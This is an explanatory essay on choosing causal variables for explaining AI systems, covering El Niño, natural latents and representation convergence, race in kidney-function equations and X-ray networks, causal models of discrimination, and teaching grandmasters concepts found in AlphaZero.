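Grouping winds by location fails because "northern" winds make the sea warm if they are weak and cool if they are strong, so no single rule for "northern" is right in both cases. Whether a summary is good enough also depends on the outcome. Grouping by strength would fail if the outcome were the exact temperature, because the two kinds of weak wind produce sea temperatures that differ by 0.3°C.

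It is also only good enough for particular interventions. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe an election with 99 voters in three blocs of 33, where the members of each bloc respond alike to two advertisements. A campaign that can only run advertisements can work with the three bloc totals without losing anything it needs. But changing one person's vote has no obvious counterpart in those totals. Beckers and Halpern also think the original definition is too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities, or of the translation ω, can hide real differences between two models. In their stricter version, the way states are summarised determines how interventions are translated. The Stanford AI Lab applies the same test to neural networks by swapping internal values between runs.

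Chalupka and colleagues accept that exact macrovariables would almost never occur, and that sciences that use coarse variables must assume the conditions hold approximately. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) offers a more general method, which yields the groups of causal feature learning in the special case where the abstraction keeps full control over the outcome.

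### Why a human concept might already pass

Woodward's criteria for choosing causal variables overlap with this test. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven of them. In plain terms, a good set of variables should meet these conditions:

1. It is clear what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside.
2. Changing it has unambiguous effects on the other variables.
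3. One can, at least in principle, change it whatever values the others have.
4. Once a variable's direct causes are known, it gives no further information about anything it doesn't affect.
5. Causes come as close as possible to determining their effects.
6. The relationships survive changes in background conditions.
7. The resulting graph correctly shows which variables depend on which.

Total cholesterol fails the second criterion. El Niño does better but may not meet it fully. Climate scientists have described several types of El Niño that all meet NOAA's definition. If two types affected a country's rainfall differently, "El Niño" would be ambiguous for that country too.

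Meeting some of these criteria also makes a word useful. People who act on a category find out when it leads to mistakes. A fishing fleet that didn't distinguish warm years from cold ones would keep making bad plans, which would give it a reason to start distinguishing them. People also tend to name things that are large and lasting enough to notice and act on, which favours coarse, stable variables such as temperature.

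But this only works where people can see their mistakes. Few people ever need to predict the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, so believing in curved impetus does them little harm. The trouble with total cholesterol became clear only when researchers compared the results of different diets. A concept is more likely to be a good causal variable if many people have used it to make decisions and could see how they turned out.

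Rice has a different worry, that the criteria help only when the aim is a causal explanation. Scientists have to choose among the variables that their data, instruments and mathematics allow, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability". A successful variable may therefore be the best one available without being the natural one. The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* goes further and argues that variables are defined subjectively before causal inference begins, and that causal inference can't validate those definitions.

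The El Niño study supports part of each view. The researchers chose the region, the measurements and the outcome, and no theorem shows that those choices were right. But once the choices were fixed, the grouping depended on facts about the Pacific rather than on what anyone wanted to find.

### Would other minds form the same concepts?

El Niño is a single case of a causal variable matching a human concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the researcher John Wentworth, is the general claim that many kinds of mind learning about the same world will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If it is true, capable AI systems should usually have internal variables that correspond to human concepts.

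Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to carry over from one mind to another. They consider two observations, X₁ and X₂, and an unobserved variable Λ that explains how they are related. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy.* Either observation is enough on its own to work out Λ.

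The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Either of two distant portions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a variable that satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must contain whatever the two observations have in common. If Alice's variable is also redundant, it is part of what the observations have in common, so Bob's variable determines it. Without redundancy, Bob's variable might not determine Alice's. For example, Bob could use X₁ itself, which trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's variable might not be recoverable from X₁. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do.

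The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Alice and Bob must already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Natural latents also don't always exist, and an exact one must be a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either observation alone. El Niño fits only loosely, because a drought in one country suggests it but doesn't prove it. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it.

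A natural latent needn't be a causal variable for the outcome an overseer cares about, either, since neither condition involves interventions. Two photographs of the same barometer might have nothing in common except the needle's position. Each photograph reveals the position, and once the position is known, neither gives any more information about the other. The position is therefore a natural latent for the photographs, but moving the needle wouldn't cause a storm.

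### Evidence from AI models

Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds converge on similar concepts in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out the likely meanings. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks seem to represent things in similar ways.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues based their Platonic Representation Hypothesis on the last point. The hypothesis is that as AI models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality. To test it, researchers give pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measure how similarly the two arrange the same items. Global measures compare the whole arrangement, while local measures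 compare only each item's nearest neighbours.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways these scores can be misleading. Larger models usually represent each item with more numbers, which raises global scores even when two representations are unrelated. They also have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, a good match by chance becomes more likely.

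Their correction is to shuffle the items many times, so that pictures no longer go with their captions, and see what scores arise by chance. If 95% of the shuffled scores are at or below τ, and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is:

(original score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Anything below zero counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, an original score of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.17.

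They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. On one common measure of global similarity, the correction lowered the correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Chance would produce an overlap of about 1% on that measure, because each item has 10 nearest neighbours out of a possible 1,023. The models increasingly agreed about which items were close together, but not about how far apart items were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

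*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks standards of agreement from weak to strong. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement at the top of this scale, but the evidence for it, the overlap between neighbours, is near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also disputes the philosophical conclusion, arguing that similar representations don't establish a single underlying reality.

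Agreement about neighbours doesn't show which variables the models use. For a pendulum with small swings, replacing angle and velocity with their sum and difference only rotates and enlarges the plot of its states, so every point keeps the same neighbours. Even if two models agreed perfectly on the whole arrangement of points, one could be using angle and velocity and the other their sum and difference.

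Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. The models in these tests learned largely from pictures that people took and text that people wrote, so some of their similarity may come from us and not directly from the world. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that two systems could converge on a distinction that no human concept adequately describes. If several networks trained at different hospitals found the same unnamed feature in knee X-rays, that would be good evidence that the feature was real, but doctors still wouldn't know what it was.

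### When the choice disappears

An overseer doesn't have to choose between human concepts and causal variables when one variable is both. People must already be able to recognise the variable, and all the states it groups together must have nearly the same effects on the outcomes that matter. If it is also meant to explain an AI's output, that output must depend on it.

El Niño comes close to being both a human concept and a true causal variable. Suppose an AI warns a farming ministry of drought because an El Niño is developing. Officials can compare the claim with published sea temperatures, farmers may remember earlier events, and scientists can warm the ocean in a climate model to see whether rainfall drops. Replacing the name with an unlabelled machine variable would make all of this harder and might not improve the forecast. The ministry would still need to check that the AI was responding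 to the warm water and not to something that usually accompanies it.

For other decisions, the name "El Niño" may be too coarse. It covers both a sea 0.6°C above normal and one 2.5°C above, so an official planning for floods should also ask for the temperature. A fishing fleet and a rainfall forecaster might need to group the same maps differently, in which case "El Niño" could be the right causal variable for only one of them.

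## Race in medical algorithms: a social category as a variable

Race affects people's lives mainly through how others classify and treat them, whereas El Niño would warm the Pacific even if nobody had named it. Yet doctors in the United States entered race into formulas for kidney function for more than twenty years, as though it were a fact about the body. Those formulas show what can go wrong when a model uses a social category to predict something physical. AI systems that read X-rays show why removing the category may not be enough.

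### The kidney equation

Muscles produce a waste substance called creatinine, which healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. Doctors measure how much is left in the blood and use an equation to estimate the glomerular filtration rate, roughly how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. *Evaluating the impact of donor eGFR and HLA-DR mismatch on graft survival* gives the standard equations of 2009 and 2021. For a man whose creatinine level C is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, they simplify to:

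2009: 141 × (0.9 / C)^1.209 × 0.993^age, then × 1.159 if he is Black
2021: 142 × (0.9 / C)^1.2 × 0.9938^age

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69, the 2009 equation estimates kidney function at 18.0, or 20.9 if his record lists him as Black. The 2021 equation gives 19.1 whatever his race. CU Anschutz explains that patients who aren't yet on dialysis need a low enough estimate to start earning priority on the US transplant list. The threshold is 20, so the old equation could put two men with identical blood tests on opposite sides of it. Under the new equation, a 50-year-old man who isn't Black and whose old estimate was 19 would get 20.2, just too high to qualify.

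Under the old equation, a Black patient reached the cutoff of 20 only when his estimate without the multiplier fell to 17.3 (20 / 1.159). If that estimate fell two points a year, a rate chosen for illustration, he would wait about 16 months for it to drop from 20 to 17.3.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the adjustment to a 1999 equation. It was based on a false theory about differences in creatinine levels and a few studies with small numbers of Black patients. In the data behind such equations, Black participants did have better kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine level. But the average difference doesn't show its cause, which might be muscle, diet, medication or the way researchers recruited participants. The multiplier used race as a proxy for all of these and applied the result to every Black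 patient, including those with little muscle or an unusual diet.

Removing race left the typical error for Black patients about the same size but reversed its direction, and it widened the gap between the two groups' errors. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, compared estimates with direct measurements, for which staff inject a tracer and time how quickly the kidneys clear it. The 2009 equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 points for Black patients and 0.5 for other patients. The 2021 equation underestimated it by 3.6 for Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 for others.

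An estimate of kidney function that is too low helps a patient who needs a transplant, but it can hurt one who needs chemotherapy, because doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when the kidneys are weak. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. Removing the race term increased the number of patients who were ineligible or needed a lower dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations nevertheless recommend race-free estimates for medication decisions.

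A better marker could reduce the need to choose which group bears the error. Nearly all the body's cells make the protein cystatin C, so its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both substances was more accurate than the new creatinine equation, and its errors differed less between racial groups. Inflammation, obesity and steroid drugs can also change cystatin C levels, but a doctor can investigate those in an individual patient, whereas "Black" doesn't identify anything to investigate. The label also covers more than one population. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that the Black participants in one research consortium's analysis were African Americans, while another consortium recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo.

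### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned race-based equations for transplant listing in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to find the Black patients whose waiting time those equations had delayed. According to SRTR, the national transplant registry, a patient qualified if an old estimate was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it. The patient's waiting time then counted from the date of that estimate.

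The Philadelphia Inquirer reports on a study of all US kidney transplants between January 2022 and June 2025. More than 21,000 Black candidates received a median credit of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off. The rate didn't change significantly for other patients and remained highest for white patients. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* adds that the rate rose both for Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined afterwards.

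The sudden rise suggests that the policy helped, though comparing dates can't rule out the effect of other changes at the same time. OPTN (2024) also found that Black candidates became more likely to get onto the list and qualify for waiting time. In an earlier report, OPTN cautioned that a fall in deaths among Black candidates might be unrelated to the policy, because deaths fell in the other groups too.

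Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Some had no early test because doctors discovered their kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, and others had been tested but nobody could find the results. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 patients at one hospital were eligible, but 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Only 109 received credit, which ranged from one month to 21 years.

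Doctors also don't base treatment decisions on the kidney function estimate alone, as the lead researcher quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* points out, so a fairer equation won't necessarily make care equally fair.

### Recognising race from X-rays

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions are abandoning race-based tools. Race is easy to remove from an equation, where it is a separate term, but a medical image has no such term to delete. Radiologists generally believed that medical images contained no recognisable sign of race.

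Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They scored the networks by AUC, which for the label "Black" is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. They also tested whether simpler information could explain the networks' performance.

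| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a different dataset | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans from a different dataset | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with the bone-density information removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |

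The information about race was spread across the image. A network could usually identify a patient's race from one ninth of a chest X-ray almost as well as from the whole. Networks still did better than chance when the researchers shrank the image to four pixels by four. They also did well on images filtered to leave only fine detail, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays.

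In one control, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored much lower, at 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the diagnosis labels suggest, though balancing the data could have made the task harder in other ways. Another research group, working with 1,296 patients, had also reported a much lower AUC of 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that this group's training method may explain the difference.

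A later explanation is that networks may pick up on differences in how hospitals take and process the images. In 2024 William Lotter found in two large collections of chest X-rays that technical settings influenced networks' predictions of race and differed somewhat between racial groups in the original data. Adjusting for these differences, without using anyone's race, also reduced diagnostic networks' known tendency to miss disease in underserved groups. Gichoya and colleagues had thought this explanation unlikely, because networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognised race. Lotter didn't claim that the settings fully explain how networks recognise race, and nobody has a complete explanation.

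These networks don't show that race is biological. The labels came from patients' descriptions of themselves, and Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how people see themselves with how others see them. A social category can leave physical traces through work, housing, diet, medical care or the choice of X-ray machine. It can also correlate with ancestry, even though people vary more genetically within races than between them.

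It is harder to tell whether networks trained to find disease use race. Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models appear to do so, citing earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified more Black patients as healthy. In their own experiments, they trained networks to recognise race, which shows that the information is available. Researchers would have to change that information inside a diagnostic network to find out whether it affects the diagnosis, as with the forces inside the planet-predicting networks.

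Removing "race" from a model's list of concepts therefore doesn't remove the information about race. Suppose a concept bottleneck model describes chest X-rays using ten clinical findings, none of which is race. Its value for "enlarged heart" could be slightly higher for Black patients than for other patients with the same heart size, just as the "bone spur" value could carry an unnamed feature of the knee. A doctor reading the ten names would see no sign of this. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making such models "colorblind" may be impossible, because no reasonable amount of blurring, noise or cropping removed the information.

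### Can anyone intervene on race?

The multiplier of 1.159 treated an association with race as if it were a fact about the body. A causal model would have to specify what changes when race changes. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland popularised the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and no experimenter can randomly assign people to races.

One solution is to study the traits other people perceive instead of a person's actual traits. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that this makes the question coherent because perception begins at a definite time. Anything that happened before a prosecutor learned a defendant's race can't be an effect of the prosecutor's perception. Experimenters can also change perceptions. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés with distinctively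 white or distinctively Black names. Employers replied to about 9.7% of the applications with white names and about 6.5% of those with Black names. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) describes experiments of this kind as interventions on one aspect of race.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, extend the idea by splitting race into components, much as researchers split total cholesterol. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, mentions skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Researchers can either expose people to a racial cue, such as a name, or compare members of the same group who differ in one component, for example by studying Black families who move to a different neighbourhood. They can then estimate the effect of something that someone could change, without having to estimate the effect of race as a whole.

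Separating race into its components would give an AI a much more useful vocabulary. "Patients from this neighbourhood live far from a kidney specialist" suggests a remedy that "Black patients see specialists later" doesn't. But this assumes that the components keep their effects when researchers separate them.

### The argument that race can't be separated from its effects

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject that assumption. Their main example is sex, though they apply the argument to race too. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate school. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men. Women were more likely to have applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

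A simple causal model has sex (S) affecting the choice of department (D), and both affecting admission (A):

D ← f(S)
A ← g(S, D)

Two invented departments can reproduce the real percentages. One accepts half its applicants and the other a quarter, regardless of sex. If 76% of men and 40% of women apply to the easier department, 44% of the men and 35% of the women get in. Changing an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed has no effect on admission, so the direct effect of sex is zero. Pearl interprets a direct effect as intentional discrimination, so by his interpretation these departments don't discriminate.

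Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection has four steps:

1. The calculation requires modularity, meaning that someone could change one causal link in the model and leave all the others, and the meaning of the variables, as they were.
2. Some of the supposed effects of a social category partly make it what it is. Part of being a woman in a particular society is being someone whom others steer towards certain careers.
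3. Changing something that partly makes up a category changes the category itself.
4. A model that holds those features fixed while changing sex therefore doesn't measure the effect of sex as it exists in our society.

The second step depends on the distinction between causal and constitutive relations. A cause is separate from its effect and comes before it, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. A constitutive relation connects a thing with what makes it that thing, and involves no order in time. For example, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule. Removing one hydrogen atom to measure its effect on the water leaves something that is no longer water and behaves differently.

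Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to show how this might apply to social categories. A causal diagram might draw arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and accepting the Pope's authority. If the arrows were modular, every Catholic could start attending synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. That seems absurd, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

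Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the second step with another example. Someone who rejects students with attached earlobes is being irrational and unkind, but we wouldn't ordinarily call it the same kind of discrimination as rejecting women. The difference is that society doesn't organise people's careers, income or status around earlobes. If it began to, having attached earlobes would take on a social meaning beyond the physical trait, and rejecting people for it would become a more serious wrong. They infer that the groups protected by discrimination law must be more than sets of people who share a bodily trait.

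The argument counts against a common practice in medicine, where researchers adjust for income, neighbourhood and insurance and then call whatever difference remains the effect of race. If those conditions are part of what race is, the remaining difference reflects whatever the researchers failed to measure, not race on its own. Calling it biological would repeat the mistake behind the kidney equation.

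The argument also affects the bundle of sticks, because studying the components one at a time could miss effects that depend on their combination. The effect of living in a poor neighbourhood, for example, may depend on race, because a bank or a police officer may treat a Black resident differently from a white one. Total cholesterol is also constitutively related to its parts, since it is their sum, but LDL affects the arteries in the same way whatever doctors call the total.

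### Replies

One reply is that individual members of a category can vary even if the category can't. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that it's easy to tell an employer about a Catholic who never attends Mass and see how the employer responds. They object only to treating that response as the effect of Catholicism apart from the Mass. But for many decisions, knowing how the employer responds is enough. An employer that ignores an application because of the name on it has treated the applicant unfairly, whatever race is.

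Distinguishing model causes from domain causes strengthens this reply. In the 2009 kidney equation, race is only an entry in a record. Changing that entry for the 50-year-old man changes his estimate from 20.9 to 18.0 and affects nothing else, so it is a clean intervention on a model cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument casts doubt on claims about what race does in the world, but not on this calculation. An auditor can't make the same change in an X-ray network, which has no entry for race. Even when a model has one, changing it alone could make a biased model look fair if the model also uses postcodes.

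Defenders of causal models can also ask which features are constitutive. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't provide a test, and they say that papal infallibility, their own example, might turn out not to be essential to Catholicism. If only a few features make up a racial category, researchers can still change the other features separately. But if almost every racial difference is part of the category, it is hard to say that racism causes any of them. The mathematics of causal models therefore can't resolve the dispute, which depends on a theory of what races are.

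*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids assuming modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals. An ordinary causal counterfactual changes one variable and leaves its past alone. A backtracking one keeps the causal laws and changes earlier events to fit. For example, if the barometer had read "low", the air pressure would probably have been low. If a Black loan applicant had been white, their parents' wealth and their school might have been different too. This fits the social nature of race better, but because so much changes at once, the method can't show whether the lender reacted to race or to wealth.

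*Causal agnosticism about race* argues more cautiously that race often violates the conditions for causal inference, so it is reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race is a cause. That may be acceptable in philosophy, but courts have to decide. In a later paper, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that some legal scholars and Supreme Court justices define one form of racial discrimination as an outcome caused by race.

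### When people respond to their category

Even a correct causal model of race may not stay correct. The philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished indifferent kinds from interactive ones. Quarks are an indifferent kind, because calling something a quark makes no difference to it. Kinds of people can be interactive, because people can learn how they are classified and respond by changing their behaviour, accepting the label or fighting it. If enough of them do, the description no longer fits the group. Experts then revise it, which may lead people to change again. Hacking called this a looping effect.

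Critics reply that things other than people also change because of how we classify them. When doctors label a bacterium dangerous, they use antibiotics against it, and it may evolve resistance. Hacking's answer was that the bacterium responds to the drug, not to the label. The practical problem for a model builder is similar in both cases, but people can react as soon as they hear about a classification, before anyone acts on it.

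Until 2022, being recorded as Black could delay a patient's place in the queue for a kidney transplant. From January 2023, it could entitle the patient to years of credit for waiting time. A model trained on records from 2021 would have learned that being recorded as Black meant a later start. By 2024 it would have been wrong for many patients because the rules had changed, although the patients' bodies had not. Patients who knew the rules could also act on them, and the lead researcher of the transplant study advises Black patients who joined the list more recently to ask whether they qualify too.

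The labels can also change. International kidney guidelines advise against using race in these equations partly because, as *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* explains, its meaning varies between places and over time. A network trained to predict the race patients reported in one decade might therefore become less accurate in the next, even if the X-rays looked the same.

Researchers could resolve the ambiguity of total cholesterol by measuring LDL and HDL, but finer measurements don't stop people from responding to a social category. Publishing an AI's explanation can itself cause a response, particularly if people learn from it that their group is a reason for better or worse treatment.

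### Race in predictions and race in audits

An explanation that uses race can make social disadvantage look like biology. "Kidney function 20.9, adjusted for Black race" sounds like a fact about the patient's kidneys, and a doctor has little reason to question it. Doctors would make a similar mistake if they attributed the racial gap in knee pain to a racial difference in sensitivity without examining the knee.

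But the race term was at least visible. Critics could object to the 1.159 in a published equation, and hospitals could recalculate each estimate without it to see who had lost waiting time. If a neural network had inferred race from scans and raised its estimates accordingly, there would have been no number to delete and no simple way to work out how much waiting time to restore to each patient.

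An explanation that uses only underlying causes has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a racial disparity. Suppose a hospital's AI decides whom to refer to a kidney specialist using missed appointments, distance from the clinic and type of insurance. Among patients with the same level of kidney disease, it refers 50% of white patients and 30% of Black patients. Each refused patient receives an accurate reason, such as "missed three appointments". The reason might even be causal, if people who miss appointments benefit less from a referral. But even a thousand of these explanations wouldn't reveal that Black patients are referred less often unless someone compared the groups.

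Discrimination law makes that comparison necessary because it defines discrimination in terms of categories such as race. Title VII, the US law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to let race, colour, religion, sex or national origin be "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. US law also bars racial discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A court that heard only about appointments and distances couldn't tell whether either law applied.

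Statistical tests of fairness need the category too. As *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* explains, they compare how well an algorithm works for different groups, and the comparisons can conflict. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another. In both groups, an algorithm detects 80% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. The error rates are equal, but a positive result is correct 67% of the time in the first group and only 47% of the time in the second. An overseer needs to know people's race to notice this conflict, but still has to decide which kind of equality to require.

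The comparison should also cover how people use an algorithm's output. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites an experiment on criminal justice in which participants judged Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, a disparity that an audit of the score alone would have missed.

The law that requires attention to a category may also restrict its use in predictions. According to *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, US constitutional law usually forbids public bodies to use sex as a proxy for other traits. The Virginia Military Institute, for example, can't treat being male as evidence of the will to succeed there, but it can set different training requirements for men and women because the courts accept that some physical differences are real. The line between permitted and forbidden uses of sex is surprisingly unclear, and drawing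 it becomes more important when predictive algorithms use sex.

A hospital can base its medical predictions on measurements such as cystatin C, leave race out of them, and still record race for legal audits. OPTN similarly banned race from the kidney equations, then used records of race to decide who should get their waiting time back. Gichoya and colleagues also want developers to report how well their models work for each racial group, and want imaging datasets to include patients' self-reported race where possible.

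Such audits can only find harm to groups that the records identify. Gichoya and colleagues had to leave out Native American patients because there were too few of them, and Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them in different ways. An audit of the same data could find that a model works equally well for Asian, Black and white patients but miss that it fails another group.

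## Chess: teaching people a machine's concepts

People can add new concepts to their vocabulary, as doctors did with LDL and eosinophils when "total cholesterol" and "asthma" proved too coarse. People overseeing an AI might learn its concepts in the same way. Chess is a convenient place to try this because computers have outplayed the best humans since the 1990s and players already have a rich vocabulary for the game.

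AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its network, which suggests that some of those concepts come from the game itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

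### Finding AlphaZero's concepts

AlphaZero has a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search that explores how the game might continue. For any position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a plan lies behind the preferred line, and that some pattern in the network's internal values is stronger along that line than along the rejected ones. They looked for a set of weights v that satisfies

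v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the internal values at move t of the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the network had only two internal values, and they were (3, 5) then (4, 5) along the preferred line and (1, 5) then (2, 6) along the rejected one. Weights of (1, 0) separate the lines, because they give the preferred line scores of 3 and 4 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 2. Weights of (0, 1) fail at the second move, where the preferred line scores 5 and the rejected line scores 6. When the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

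Many sets of weights can pass the test, so the method favours those that use few of the network's values. It also compares the preferred line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger player scores about 61% of the points.

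Most of the resulting candidates were useless or already familiar, and two filters removed them:

1. *Teachability.* The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. A useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does.
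2. *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match.

The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both. The first figure comes from the rule for choosing a student that didn't already know the concept, so it doesn't mean that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. For the concepts that passed, a student needed only 50 passes through a small set of examples to play positions involving the concept as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of learning from its own games.

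The novelty filter compares games, not what players know, so it could label an idea as new when grandmasters understand it but seldom have a chance to use it. Also, a direction that separates good lines from bad ones isn't necessarily a model cause. Proving that it is would require an intervention inside the network.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. According to the earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players worked at home and had two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour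 for the solutions. A correct move counted as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. That figure must be too small, because results with this average and this mix of gains, ties and losses have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

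It is also unclear what the players learned. The study used random positions as a comparison when teaching the weaker version of AlphaZero, but it reports no such comparison for the grandmasters. An hour with any of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have helped them just as much, by encouraging them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but think players who search for hidden ideas professionally are less likely to be influenced this way.

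One puzzle shows how subtle the ideas are. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into moving a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the protection of Black's king, which later let White give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop together worth six. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

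The players called the ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural". One said that an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. The preprint also records an objection that one of AlphaZero's choices was "practically definitely a wrong move". These comments do not define the concepts. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but that description would fit much good chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the concept's examples have in common.

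### Learning by imitation in Go

Go players have learned from machines, even though AlphaGo's 37th move still has no agreed explanation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found that human play improved after AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured their "tension", meaning how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Tension peaked in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and then settled closer to the engines' level.

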